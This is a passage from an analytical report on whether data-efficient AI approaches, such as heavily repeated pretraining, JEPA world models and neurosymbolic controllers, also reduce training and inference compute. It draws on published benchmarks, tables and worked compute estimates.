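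In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) achieved larger data savings with less compute. They worked on the Slowrun challenge, which gives entrants 100 million tokens and no limit on compute. Their method alternates between large and small adjustments to the parameters during a single training run, and saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before it. The final system combines the copies, giving more weight to those that correct each other's mistakes.

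The table compares the tokens these systems processed with the number of tokens that ordinary training needs for the same result.

| System | Passes over 100 million tokens | Tokens processed | Ordinary training tokens matched | Tokens processed per token matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight separate networks | 256 | 25.6 billion | 1.0 billion | 26 |
| q0, short run | 56 | 5.6 billion | 1.0 billion | 5.6 |
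| q0, standard run | 256 | 25.6 billion | 1.2 billion | 21 |
| q0, long run | 960 | 96 billion | 1.29 billion | 75 |

The last column shows how much extra compute it takes to save data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that repeated text is almost as good as fresh text for about the first four passes, so a developer can cut the data to a quarter for about the same compute. A tenfold saving takes between 5.6 and 26 times the compute, depending on the method, and the compute needed for further savings then rises quickly. When Mandal and colleagues went from 256 to 960 passes, their compute nearly quadrupled, but the saving in data rose only from about 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

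The training run used more compute than the table shows. The network sends every token through ten of its 30 layers five times, so each token goes through 70 layers of calculation instead of 30. This adds no parameters, so the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens underestimates the compute. With this correction, the short run uses about 13 times the compute that a network of the same size would need for one ordinary pass over a billion tokens.

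Inference compute can go up too. The best version of q0 combines 128 copies, which must all process every token, although 16 copies do almost as well. Developers can avoid most of this extra compute by training one small network to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues did this with an ensemble of eight networks and kept 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the inference compute, though this took still more training.

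Training time is a separate limit. Each update to a network starts from the result of the previous one, so a developer can't do them all at once by buying more GPUs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that getting the best result from repeated data can take so many successive updates that it becomes impractical.

Researchers are still finding more efficient ways to use extra compute to make up for scarce text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that better settings and ensembles lowered prediction error by more than 0.15 nats, the unit used to measure it, compared with the previous recipe. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula for how much a developer gains from using extra compute on repeated or paraphrased text, and for whether compute, data or network size is the limiting factor.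 These methods make better use of scarce text when compute is plentiful, but they aren't meant to use less compute than ordinary training does when there is enough text.

### Two hours of Atari

Game-playing agents have reduced their data use much more. The Atari 100k test gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. DQN, the DeepMind agent that made these games a standard test in 2015, practised each one for the equivalent of 38 days. In 2021, EfficientZero beat the human reference score in the median game after two hours of play, about 500 times less than DQN had.

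EfficientZero learns a model of the game and uses it to try out dozens of possible continuations before each move, so it does far more computation per action than DQN. BBF, a 2023 agent that also reached human level, doesn't plan ahead, but it uses a much larger network than DQN and trains on its stored experience more often. It adjusts the network eight times for every action, while DQN did so once every four actions.

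BBF therefore makes 32 times as many adjustments per action as DQN, but from 500 times fewer actions, so it makes about 16 times fewer adjustments in total. Its training compute is lower than DQN's only if each adjustment to its larger network takes less than 16 times as much compute. Even then, it saves much less compute than data.

### Cases where both costs fell

Some improvements save data without using more compute. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the usual settings, it averaged 30.6% on three mathematics tests. When they instead updated the model's parameters after smaller batches of text, the average rose to 34.5% with the same tokens and number of FLOP.

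They then used repeated passes and ensembles. Four networks together scored 40.4%, while a single network trained on all 73 billion tokens of the collection scored 39.2%. If each of the four made no more than four passes, they processed at most 64 billion tokens in total. Training them would then have taken less compute than the single run, with about an eighteenth of the data. Running four networks still takes four times as much compute as running one.

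Over a longer period, most of the savings in both data and compute seem to have come from better text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired model designs from different years with training texts from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. A network that reaches the same score with a twelfth of the compute will usually have trained on less text as well.

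That saves both data and compute, but it is weak evidence that the model itself learns more efficiently. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in the past few years, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. Forethought defines progress in AI software as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and it too suspects that better data explains much of the measured gain. It expects AI systems to remain less sample-efficient than people even when they match human researchers overall.

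### What the new laboratories say about compute

Flapping Airplanes talked almost entirely about data at first, but in January 2026 its founders said that most of their first funding round would go on compute, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). Aidan Smith, one of the founders, suspected that data-efficient models might be larger than today's and no cheaper to run, because he thought the brain uses more compute per token than current models do. *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, by the investor Sequoia Capital, says that data, not compute, is the bottleneck to further scaling. That is a reason to want a model that learns more from each token, even if it needs more compute.

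By October the company had raised another $1 billion and was working on ways to train AI with less compute as well as less data, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). Co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data. The compute work Stanciuc describes is the company's own version of the software that runs Nvidia's GPUs. Getting 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable, as Spector said, but that kind of gain comes from keeping chips busier and doesn't reduce the number of operations a model needs.

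In January the founders planned to release some of their research soon. In October the company still had no product, and the report of its new funding mentions no experimental results on data efficiency. Core Automation, which aims to use 100 times less data, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion when The Decoder reported on it. Neither company has given a compute figure or reported measurements of its own models, so their compute needs can't be calculated yet.

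Their commercial case doesn't depend on using less compute. TBPN Digest lists robotics, scientific discovery and trading among the fields where customers have too little data. A company that can't get more data at any price may be willing to pay for more compute.

### When a saving in data becomes a saving in compute

Training on a hundredth of the data saves compute only if the compute used per token of data rises less than a hundredfold. That figure depends on the number of passes over the data, the size of the network and any extra processing of each token, and these factors multiply together. If Core Automation met its target with a network three times larger and ten passes instead of one, training compute would fall by a factor of just over three. With 50 passes, it would rise by half.

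For pretraining on text, existing methods can cut the data to a quarter while using about the same total compute, but cutting it further uses more compute than it saves. A new learning principle could need much less compute for the same reduction in data, and the brain is some evidence that one exists. But a new method that matched the brain in the comparison above would need 75,000 times fewer words and only 15 times less compute.

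A model that learns from less data would use less compute for inference only if its network were also smaller or it needed fewer steps to solve a problem. The Wellesley essay is therefore wrong to assume that such a model would also need smaller data centres to run.

Learning from less data is most likely to save compute when the learner has to generate its own data. In reinforcement learning, each token of an LLM's attempts at a task takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to learn from. A method that needed a hundredth as many attempts would reduce the compute for both steps a hundredfold, provided it didn't use more compute per attempt. Similarly, Waymo's system has driven billions of miles in simulation, and needing fewer miles would save compute because each one has to be simulated.

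## Do world-model architectures need less compute?

An agent with a world model can try out an action on the model before taking it in reality. Some world models, called generative, predict every pixel of the next image. LeCun's JEPA design predicts only a short numerical summary of that image. A shorter prediction should take less calculation, which is the main reason to expect a JEPA to need less compute.

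### How a JEPA works

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes one of the simplest versions, in which two networks, an encoder and a predictor, train together.

The encoder turns a camera image into a list of 192 numbers, its representation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, so the representation is 784 times smaller. The predictor takes the representation of the current image and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the representation of the next image. The encoder then processes the real next image, and the training program compares the two results:

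loss = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here z(t+1) is the representation of the real next image and ẑ(t+1) is the predicted one. The first term is the squared distance between them. Training on this term alone would fail, because the encoder could output the same 192 numbers for every image. In this failure, which researchers call collapse, the predictor is always right but the representations contain no information.

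The second term prevents collapse by penalising the encoder when its representations of many images, Z, don't follow a bell curve in every direction. The training program projects Z onto 1,024 random lines and measures how far the distribution along each line departs from a bell curve. The penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1.

Other JEPAs avoid collapse differently. DINO-WM uses an encoder trained by another project and leaves it unchanged. V-JEPA 2, a larger system from Meta, takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of its own encoder.

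To plan, LeWorldModel also encodes a picture of the goal. The planning program generates 300 random action sequences and uses the predictor to work out where each would lead after five steps. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted representation and the goal's. It keeps the best 30, samples 300 new sequences similar to them, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. One plan can therefore take 45,000 predictions, although each takes little compute because the predictor has only 10 million parameters.

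### LeCun's case for a cheaper learner

LeCun argues that a network trained on text must be large because much of what people write consists of isolated facts, such as names and dates. These can't be worked out from one another, so the network has to store each one separately. Video is far more redundant. Falling objects, for example, behave much the same way in every clip, so a network can learn one regularity that covers a lot of footage.

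Predicting representations should save more compute. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass. A model that predicts pixels has to predict where every blade is, even though the exact positions are unpredictable. A JEPA can represent the path of a moving object and leave out the grass.

Storing facts helps explain why LLMs are large, but this doesn't show that a JEPA could do the same work with a smaller network. Part of the expected saving in compute comes from storing fewer facts, and a system that answers medical questions has to store medical facts or look them up, however it was trained.

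Leaving out detail also loses information about what will happen next. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on planning error that depends on the length of the representation. A shorter representation needs fewer training examples but loses more of this information. In the paper's experiments, predicting representations held up better than predicting the raw input when observations were unpredictable, as LeCun's argument implies.

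Neither LeCun nor his company, AMI Labs, appears to have published an estimate of how much compute a JEPA would need for general intelligence. In public, LeCun has mainly argued that LLMs are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained this view at the RAISE summit in July 2026.

Quartz presents AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, as a bet against ever-larger chatbots and the spending behind them. But the investment research firm Sacra lists compute as one of the company's two main costs, along with staff, because training on large amounts of video takes so much computation. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said that the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). For now, the evidence must come from published experiments,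 several of them by LeCun and his former colleagues at Meta.

### LeWorldModel: four small tasks on one GPU

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on a single GPU. Even if the GPU sustained 10^15 FLOP/s, three hours of training would use about 10^19 FLOP. That is 10 million to 100 million times less than the leading LLM runs of 2026 used.

The model learns only a very narrow domain. Maes and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of four simulated tasks, using 10,000 or 20,000 recordings of that task. In Two-Room, a dot has to pass through a door to reach a target. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves to a target. In Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it somewhere else.

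LeWorldModel is best known for planning up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which is also a JEPA. DINO-WM describes each image with about 200 times as many tokens, so each prediction takes longer. LeWorldModel is only about as fast as PLDM, a JEPA that also uses compact representations. The 48-fold difference therefore reflects the shorter representation and doesn't measure how much compute JEPAs save over other kinds of AI. The paper's other three baselines learn to choose actions directly, and it didn't compare LeWorldModel with any generative world model or LLM.

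Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, developed a faster version and report the following success rates.

| Method | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% | 79.5% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% | 84.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% | 85.8% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 90.5% |

LeWorldModel matches DINO-WM on average, but it does worse on Cube, which is visually more complex, and on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that Two-Room has too little variety for the anti-collapse penalty to work well.

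They also ran a fairer test that gave two JEPAs, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, the same number of FLOP for planning at inference. LeWorldModel did much better on both Push-T and Cube. The two models' training compute is harder to compare, because DINO-WM depends on an encoder that had already trained on about 124 million images.

### V-JEPA 2: a million hours of video

V-JEPA 2 is a better guide to how much compute a general-purpose JEPA needs. Its encoder has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden parts of each clip. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of robot video. The resulting system could pick up and move objects in two laboratories that were not in its training data.

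V-JEPA 2 needed little robot data. After training on 23,000 robot recordings, it put a cup in the right place in 80% of trials. Octo, a system that learns by imitation, succeeded in 15%, even though it had trained on more than a million robot recordings and Assran and colleagues had tuned it further for their type of robot. The saving was in robot data, which is scarce, and the million hours of ordinary video helped make it possible.

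Training the encoder on long, high-resolution clips throughout would have taken one Nvidia A100 GPU about 60 years. Assran and colleagues cut this by a factor of 8.4 by using short, low-resolution clips until the last stage. The result was about seven GPU-years, or at most 7×10^22 FLOP at the chip's top speed of about 3×10^14 FLOP/s. Training GPT-3 took roughly four times as much compute. The reduction comes from the training schedule rather than from predicting representations, so developers of other video models could use the same schedule.

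Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point, and more than tripling the size of the encoder added another 1.5 points. The small gain from extra video fits LeCun's view that video is redundant, although scores were already above 84%, which left limited room to improve.

The strongest evidence that JEPAs need less compute than generative models comes from planning. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, on the same robot tasks, using the same search method and RTX 4090 graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and tested ten times as many candidate actions, so each candidate took about 1/150 as long. V-JEPA 2 also placed a cup correctly in 80% of trials, compared with 0% for Cosmos.

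The hardware and tasks were the same, but the models differed in more than how they make predictions. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and had trained on 20 million hours of video. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously reported using it to control a robot. A smaller generative model built for robot control might narrow the gap.

V-JEPA 2 also has practical limits. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For pick-and-place tasks, they had to supply pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal.

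### Bigger JEPAs follow a scaling curve

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, measured what happens when a JEPA gets more compute. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, using an encoder from an updated V-JEPA 2 that they left unchanged. Training compute ranged from 2×10^19 to 9.5×10^22 FLOP. Prediction error fell along a smooth curve:

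L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

In this formula, C is training compute, L is the prediction error and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A, α and γ are constants chosen to fit the measurements. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. LLM developers use similar curves to decide how large a model to train.

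Harder skills appeared only with more compute. These are the approximate levels in simulation.

| Skill | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a target | 10^20 |
| Moving the arm while holding an object | 3×10^20 |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10^21, with no further improvement after 10^22 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | 10^22 |

Learning to push an object took about 100 times as much compute as learning to move the arm. On a real robot, the largest RoboJEPA model grasped objects in 67% of trials but completed only 27% of pick-and-place tasks. A competing robot model, π0.5, succeeded in 5% of grasps and 53% of pick-and-place trials. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because π0.5 follows written instructions while RoboJEPA works from a picture of the goal.

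Larger models didn't do better on every task at first. When training covered predictions only two steps ahead, a model with 300 million parameters was better at reaching around an obstacle than one with a billion. Larger models did better after the researchers extended the predictions to ten steps and used sharper images in the final phase of training.

RoboJEPA's largest run used about a third as much compute as GPT-3 and a thousandth as much as an LLM run of 10^26 FLOP, not counting the earlier training of the encoder. The total is low because this research is at an early stage. Zholus and colleagues think their models have learned nearly all they can from the 15,022 hours of video available, and that further progress will probably need more varied data. A JEPA that could do most of what people do would need to learn far more than how to push objects, and nothing in these results suggests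 that it could do so with the same amount of compute.

### The cost of planning

A small network can still need a lot of compute if each decision takes thousands of predictions. V-JEPA 2 evaluates 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds to choose an action, which takes 8,000 predictions. Each prediction covers 256 patches of an image. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each patch, a predictor with 300 million parameters uses about 1.5×10^11 FLOP per prediction, or 1.2×10^15 per action. An LLM with 100 billion parameters could generate 6,000 tokens with the same compute.

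Longer plans make the problem worse because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Errors also build up, since each prediction starts from the previous one. Cui and colleagues derive an upper limit on planning error that rises in proportion to the number of steps.

One response is to plan in levels, with a coarse plan at the top and short, detailed plans below it. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed 30 JEPAs of this kind on an Nvidia H200 GPU. On long tasks, the search for actions took about 97% of the running time, and the slowest set-up averaged 92.5 seconds per attempt. They then trained additional networks to propose good plans directly, which made long tasks 9.6 to 18.8 times faster and raised success rates by up to 33 percentage points.

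Li and colleagues also found that a more thorough search can lead to worse actions. On Push-T, the world model predicted that the original search's plans would end much closer to the goal than the learned planner's. In practice, the search's plans succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 48% for the learned planner's. The search had probably settled on unusual actions for which the model's predictions were wrong.

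Other methods reduce the compute needed for planning. Gao and Xu's model predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once instead of step by step, which cut planning time on an RTX 4090 from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds. Maes and colleagues report under one second for LeWorldModel, but they used their own set-up, so the two papers' timings can't be compared with each other. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a model that does extra calculation mainly where a better prediction could change which plan is chosen. These savings are all recent and came from better planning methods, so planning may well come to need much less compute.

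### World models that generate images

Generative world models are moving towards more compute. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore, and generates each frame as the user moves. DeepMind has not published a formal paper on Genie 3 (Wang, Deng and colleagues, *From Generation to Simulation*, 2026), and the model's training compute is not public.

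Training world models, which simulate the real world, takes far more computing power than training today's language models because they have to process high-resolution video, according to Fortune (2026). This is more convincing as a forecast than as a description of current world models, which Odyssey's Oliver Cameron compares to GPT-2. The evidence is clearer that running them takes more compute. Cameron has said that Odyssey 2 needs a whole H200 chip, which costs up to $40,000, for each user, whereas a chip running an LLM can serve dozens at once. World Labs (2026), another world-model developer, announced in September that it would join the chipmaker AMD, partly to scale up its work and get closer to the hardware.

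JEPAs seem to need less compute to train than models that predict pixels. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports that its model needed about 40% as many training steps as a generative model with comparable abilities, and was about ten times cheaper than pixel-based world models. The tenfold figure compares models with different abilities, because the generative models the paper cites include OpenAI's Sora, which produces realistic video that a JEPA can't.

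Masked autoencoders, networks that learn about images by filling in missing pixels, are a closer comparison. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes early JEPAs as substantially more computationally efficient than masked autoencoders. Both methods aim to produce useful representations of images, so this supports LeCun's claim that not predicting pixels saves training compute.

### Comparing a JEPA with an LLM

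Savings over video generators are weak evidence of savings over LLMs, because LLMs don't predict pixels. They predict tokens, which are already compact, each standing for most of a word.

A JEPA has competed with an LLM-based model on one test, in which the models watch a video of someone cooking and predict what the person will do one second later. The smallest V-JEPA 2 encoder, with 300 million parameters and a small classifier on top, scored 32.7% when it could make five guesses. PlausiVL, which uses an LLM and has 8 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many, scored 27.6%. But Assran and colleagues don't compare the compute each model used. The test also suits a video model, and the answers come from a fixed list of kitchen actions.

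There is no comparable evidence for the tasks LLMs do best. LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA don't use text. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to an LLM, and it then reached 84% accuracy on one test. None of the three papers reports a JEPA that writes, codes or does mathematics without an LLM. Nobody can yet calculate a compute-equivalent gain for JEPAs over LLMs, because that would require a task that both do equally well.

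World models and LLMs may end up working together. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting models like theirs to LLMs so that people can describe a goal in words instead of supplying a picture of it. Such a system would need compute for the world model and its planning as well as for the LLM.

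## Do neurosymbolic systems need less compute?

A neurosymbolic system keeps part of its knowledge outside the neural network, in symbols and rules, whereas a JEPA or an LLM keeps everything it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Supporters of neurosymbolic systems expect the network to need less training because it has less to learn. They also expect exact reasoning to take less compute when a conventional program does it.

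### One rule for every size of puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short program solves it for any number of disks, n:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same program.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
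3. Move the n − 1 disks on top of it, using this same program.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and about a million for 20. The disks can stand in 3^n arrangements, or 27 for three disks and about 3.5 billion for 20. The program needs no examples, but a network that memorised the best move for every arrangement would need three times as many examples for each extra disk. The network might learn the general pattern instead, but that isn't guaranteed.

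It also takes little compute to run. At 100 operations per move, solving 20 disks takes about 10^8 operations. An LLM with 100 billion parameters that wrote out the same moves at ten tokens each would use about 2×10^18 FLOP, 20 billion times as many. But the LLM could write the program in a few hundred tokens, using less than 10^14 FLOP, and let an ordinary processor work out the moves. Today's LLMs can do this when they have access to a computer. This saving in inference compute therefore doesn't require a new paradigm, and it leaves the LLM's training compute unchanged.

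Symbols also let a system recombine its skills. A robot that can pick up and put down one block can play the game with any number of blocks if a planning program chooses the moves. The planner needs to know what must be true before each action and what the action changes. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This is easy with four blocks, which have only 81 arrangements, but searching all 3.5 billion arrangements of 20 blocks would take far more compute. The three-step program avoids the search, but someone has to discover it first.

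### The Tufts robot study

The strongest measured case comes from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a neurosymbolic controller with π0 on a simulated robot arm that plays the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of disks. π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

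In the neurosymbolic controller, an object detector locates the blocks, a conventional planner chooses the moves and small neural networks carry them out. The controller learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a block, none of which showed a whole game of Towers of Hanoi. π0 learned from 300 recordings of games. One version of π0 received only the instruction to play the game, while another received a correct plan, one step at a time.

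| | Neurosymbolic | π0, one instruction | π0, given correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40.4 hours | 39.7 hours |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

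The neurosymbolic controller used about 80 times less energy than the vision-language-action model (VLA) to train and about ten times less to play a three-block game. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* puts the running energy at 5% of the VLA's, but the measured figures were 8% for single moves and 10% for three-block games. Duggan and colleagues didn't count FLOP, but both systems trained on the same graphics card and kept it fully busy, so the 71-fold difference in training time roughly indicates the difference in training compute.

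These figures cover only the fine-tuning of π0, which had already been trained on a large collection of robot data. Including that earlier training would widen the gap for this one puzzle. But developers can adapt the same pretrained VLA to many other jobs, spreading the pretraining compute across them, whereas the neurosymbolic controller needs new demonstrations for each new skill.

The success rates in the three-block game are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem, because more precise movements are enough to explain nearly the whole difference. The game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed 38% of the time, close to the 34% that π0 achieved. At 99% per move, all seven succeed 93% of the time, close to the neurosymbolic controller's 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements, and correct plans didn't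 help it. The four-block game is better evidence that symbolic reasoning helps. By the same calculation, π0 should have won 12% of those games, but it won none because it repeated the movements it had learned for three blocks.

### What the controller knew in advance

The neurosymbolic controller uses a method from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A person demonstrates each skill, names it, and marks which images show the same arrangement of objects. This produces a graph of arrangements and the moves that connect them. A logic solver then finds the simplest set of preconditions and effects that would generate the same graph.

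Nobody programs in the rule about larger blocks, but the method assumes that the graph contains every legal move and no illegal ones, and such a graph already encodes the rule. Duggan and colleagues also trained the detector to find the blocks, and a user has to specify the starting position and the goal. π0 had to infer all of this from recordings.

That help does greatly reduce the data needed. Lorang and colleagues found that networks trained to imitate whole games failed the Tower of Hanoi completely, even after 500 demonstrations. The symbols also make the movements easier to learn. Each action's description mentions only the objects it changes, so a program can remove everything else from the network's input.

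In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomes the Tufts results. He has long argued for hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical methods help with planning and reasoning. He thinks LLMs are efficient at pattern recognition when the results needn't be perfect, but inefficient at planning. Better generalisation matters as much to his case as lower energy use. He calls the hybrid approach "not a panacea" and the Tufts model "purpose-built", and he would like a general system that can work out what each situation requires. He claims that hybrids are a better starting point than LLMs, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that general intelligence will need thousands of times less compute.

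### Olympiad geometry

The best-known neurosymbolic system is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024. It proves geometry theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system divides the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies rules of geometry to the facts in a problem until it finds the proof or runs out of new conclusions. If it runs out, the language model adds a point to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and the language model learned which ones are useful from 100 million proofs that the engine had generated from random diagrams.

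The following results are for 30 IMO problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine with points from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| HAGeo's faster engine with random points | 25 |
| HAGeo's faster engine with better human-written rules | 28 |

The last two rows come from *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which also identifies a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs. The paper's system, HAGeo, has no neural network. When it adds points to a diagram, it gives priority to those where several lines or circles meet. It runs on an ordinary 64-core processor and solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests in under 20 seconds each.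 A purely symbolic program therefore reached a very high standard in olympiad geometry without any training compute.

The 30 problems cover a narrow field, though, which leaves out geometric inequalities, combinatorial geometry and the rest of mathematics. In July 2025, general LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six IMO problems at gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language. LLM-based systems have since moved on to research problems that had been open for decades. They use far more compute than HAGeo but also handle a much wider range of problems, so comparing the two doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain for mathematics as a whole.

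### Searching for programs

In the systems described so far, people wrote the solver. Program synthesis has the computer write it, by searching for a program that reproduces a set of examples. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, co-founded Ndea in 2025 to combine this search with deep learning. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the task is to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

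Chollet's main argument is about data. A short program that fits three examples is unlikely to do so by luck, so a few examples can be enough to identify the right one. Deep learning usually needs many more. (Very small neural networks have also done well on ARC, so success there doesn't require explicit programs.) The difficulty is the number of programs to search:

number of candidates = b^L

Here b is the number of instructions available at each step and L is the length of the program. With 50 instructions, there are about 10^17 programs of ten steps. If testing each one takes 1,000 FLOP, the search takes 10^20 FLOP, or two weeks on an RTX 4090. Searching programs of 20 steps would take 10^37 FLOP, ten billion times as much as the largest training run of 2026. Program synthesis can therefore need more compute than deep learning even when it needs far less data.

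Proponents such as Chollet reply that a neural network can guide the search. Suppose it narrows the 50 choices at each step to five and never discards the right one. That leaves about 10^14 candidate programs of 20 steps. Even with a billion-parameter network that spends 2×10^9 FLOP on each candidate, the search takes about 2×10^23 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train GPT-3. At 40 steps, however, the total is back to about 10^37 FLOP. Guidance doubles the length of program the search can reach, but the compute needed still grows exponentially with length.

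AlphaGeometry shows that learned guidance can reduce the amount of search needed. Trinh and colleagues report that it still solved 21 of the 30 problems with less than 2% of its usual search budget. The human-written rules in their comparison solved fewer, even with far more search. But the returns from extra search can diminish quickly. When Duan and colleagues raised HAGeo's attempts per problem from 2,048 to 8,192 on a harder set of 409 problems, the number it solved rose only from 263 to 287, and it solved just two of the 22 hardest.

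A better reply is that a system can save useful routines and reuse them. Suppose a 20-step program consists of four routines of five steps each. If easier tasks let the system find each routine separately, each search covers about 300 million candidates, and combining the finished routines adds a few million. The saving is vast, but it depends on having easier tasks from which the system can learn the right routines.

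### Supplying the symbols

A search also needs a language for stating the problem. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate olympiad problems into HAGeo's geometric language. Fewer than 20% of the translations passed an automatic check, and the researchers corrected others by hand. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) describes an extended language that can express 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The share of all these problems that the system solved rose from 54% to 84%, partly because it could express more of them. Critics of this dependence on human design often cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods usually win as computation grows.

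Hand-written symbols still help a lot in robotics. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner built on LeWorldModel, the small JEPA, in a simulated world of blocks. With hand-written labels for its actions, the planner succeeded in over 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills in a row. With the best codes it had learned, it did as well on single-skill tasks, but its success rate fell to between half and three quarters of that level on tasks of two to five skills. Much of the difference came from the hand-written rules about which actions were possible. Beyond six skills, the search became the main limit.

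Proponents expect large models to take over more of this work. In *Build on Priors* (Lorang, Huemer and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash labeled demonstrations for a real forklift. It named the skill correctly 98% of the time but correctly judged whether two images showed the same state only 85% of the time, so a person still had to check the graph. With 30 demonstrations, the forklift succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 98% for a controller that took experts months to design.

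This greatly reduces human labour, but it reintroduces a large pretrained model. The tests also used at most ten kinds of action, and Lorang and colleagues warn that the search for rules could become intractable with many more.

### Hybrids that keep the large model

Many systems described as neurosymbolic add a symbolic part to a large model. In *NS-VLA* (2026), adding a symbolic plan to an unchanged vision-language-action model raised the success rate on a real robot from 40% to 60%. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that used large pretrained models and a symbolic map of the objects in the scene to complete the Tower of Hanoi. Even AlphaGeometry moved toward using a large model, as the improvements in its second version included Google's Gemini LLM, according to Scientific American.

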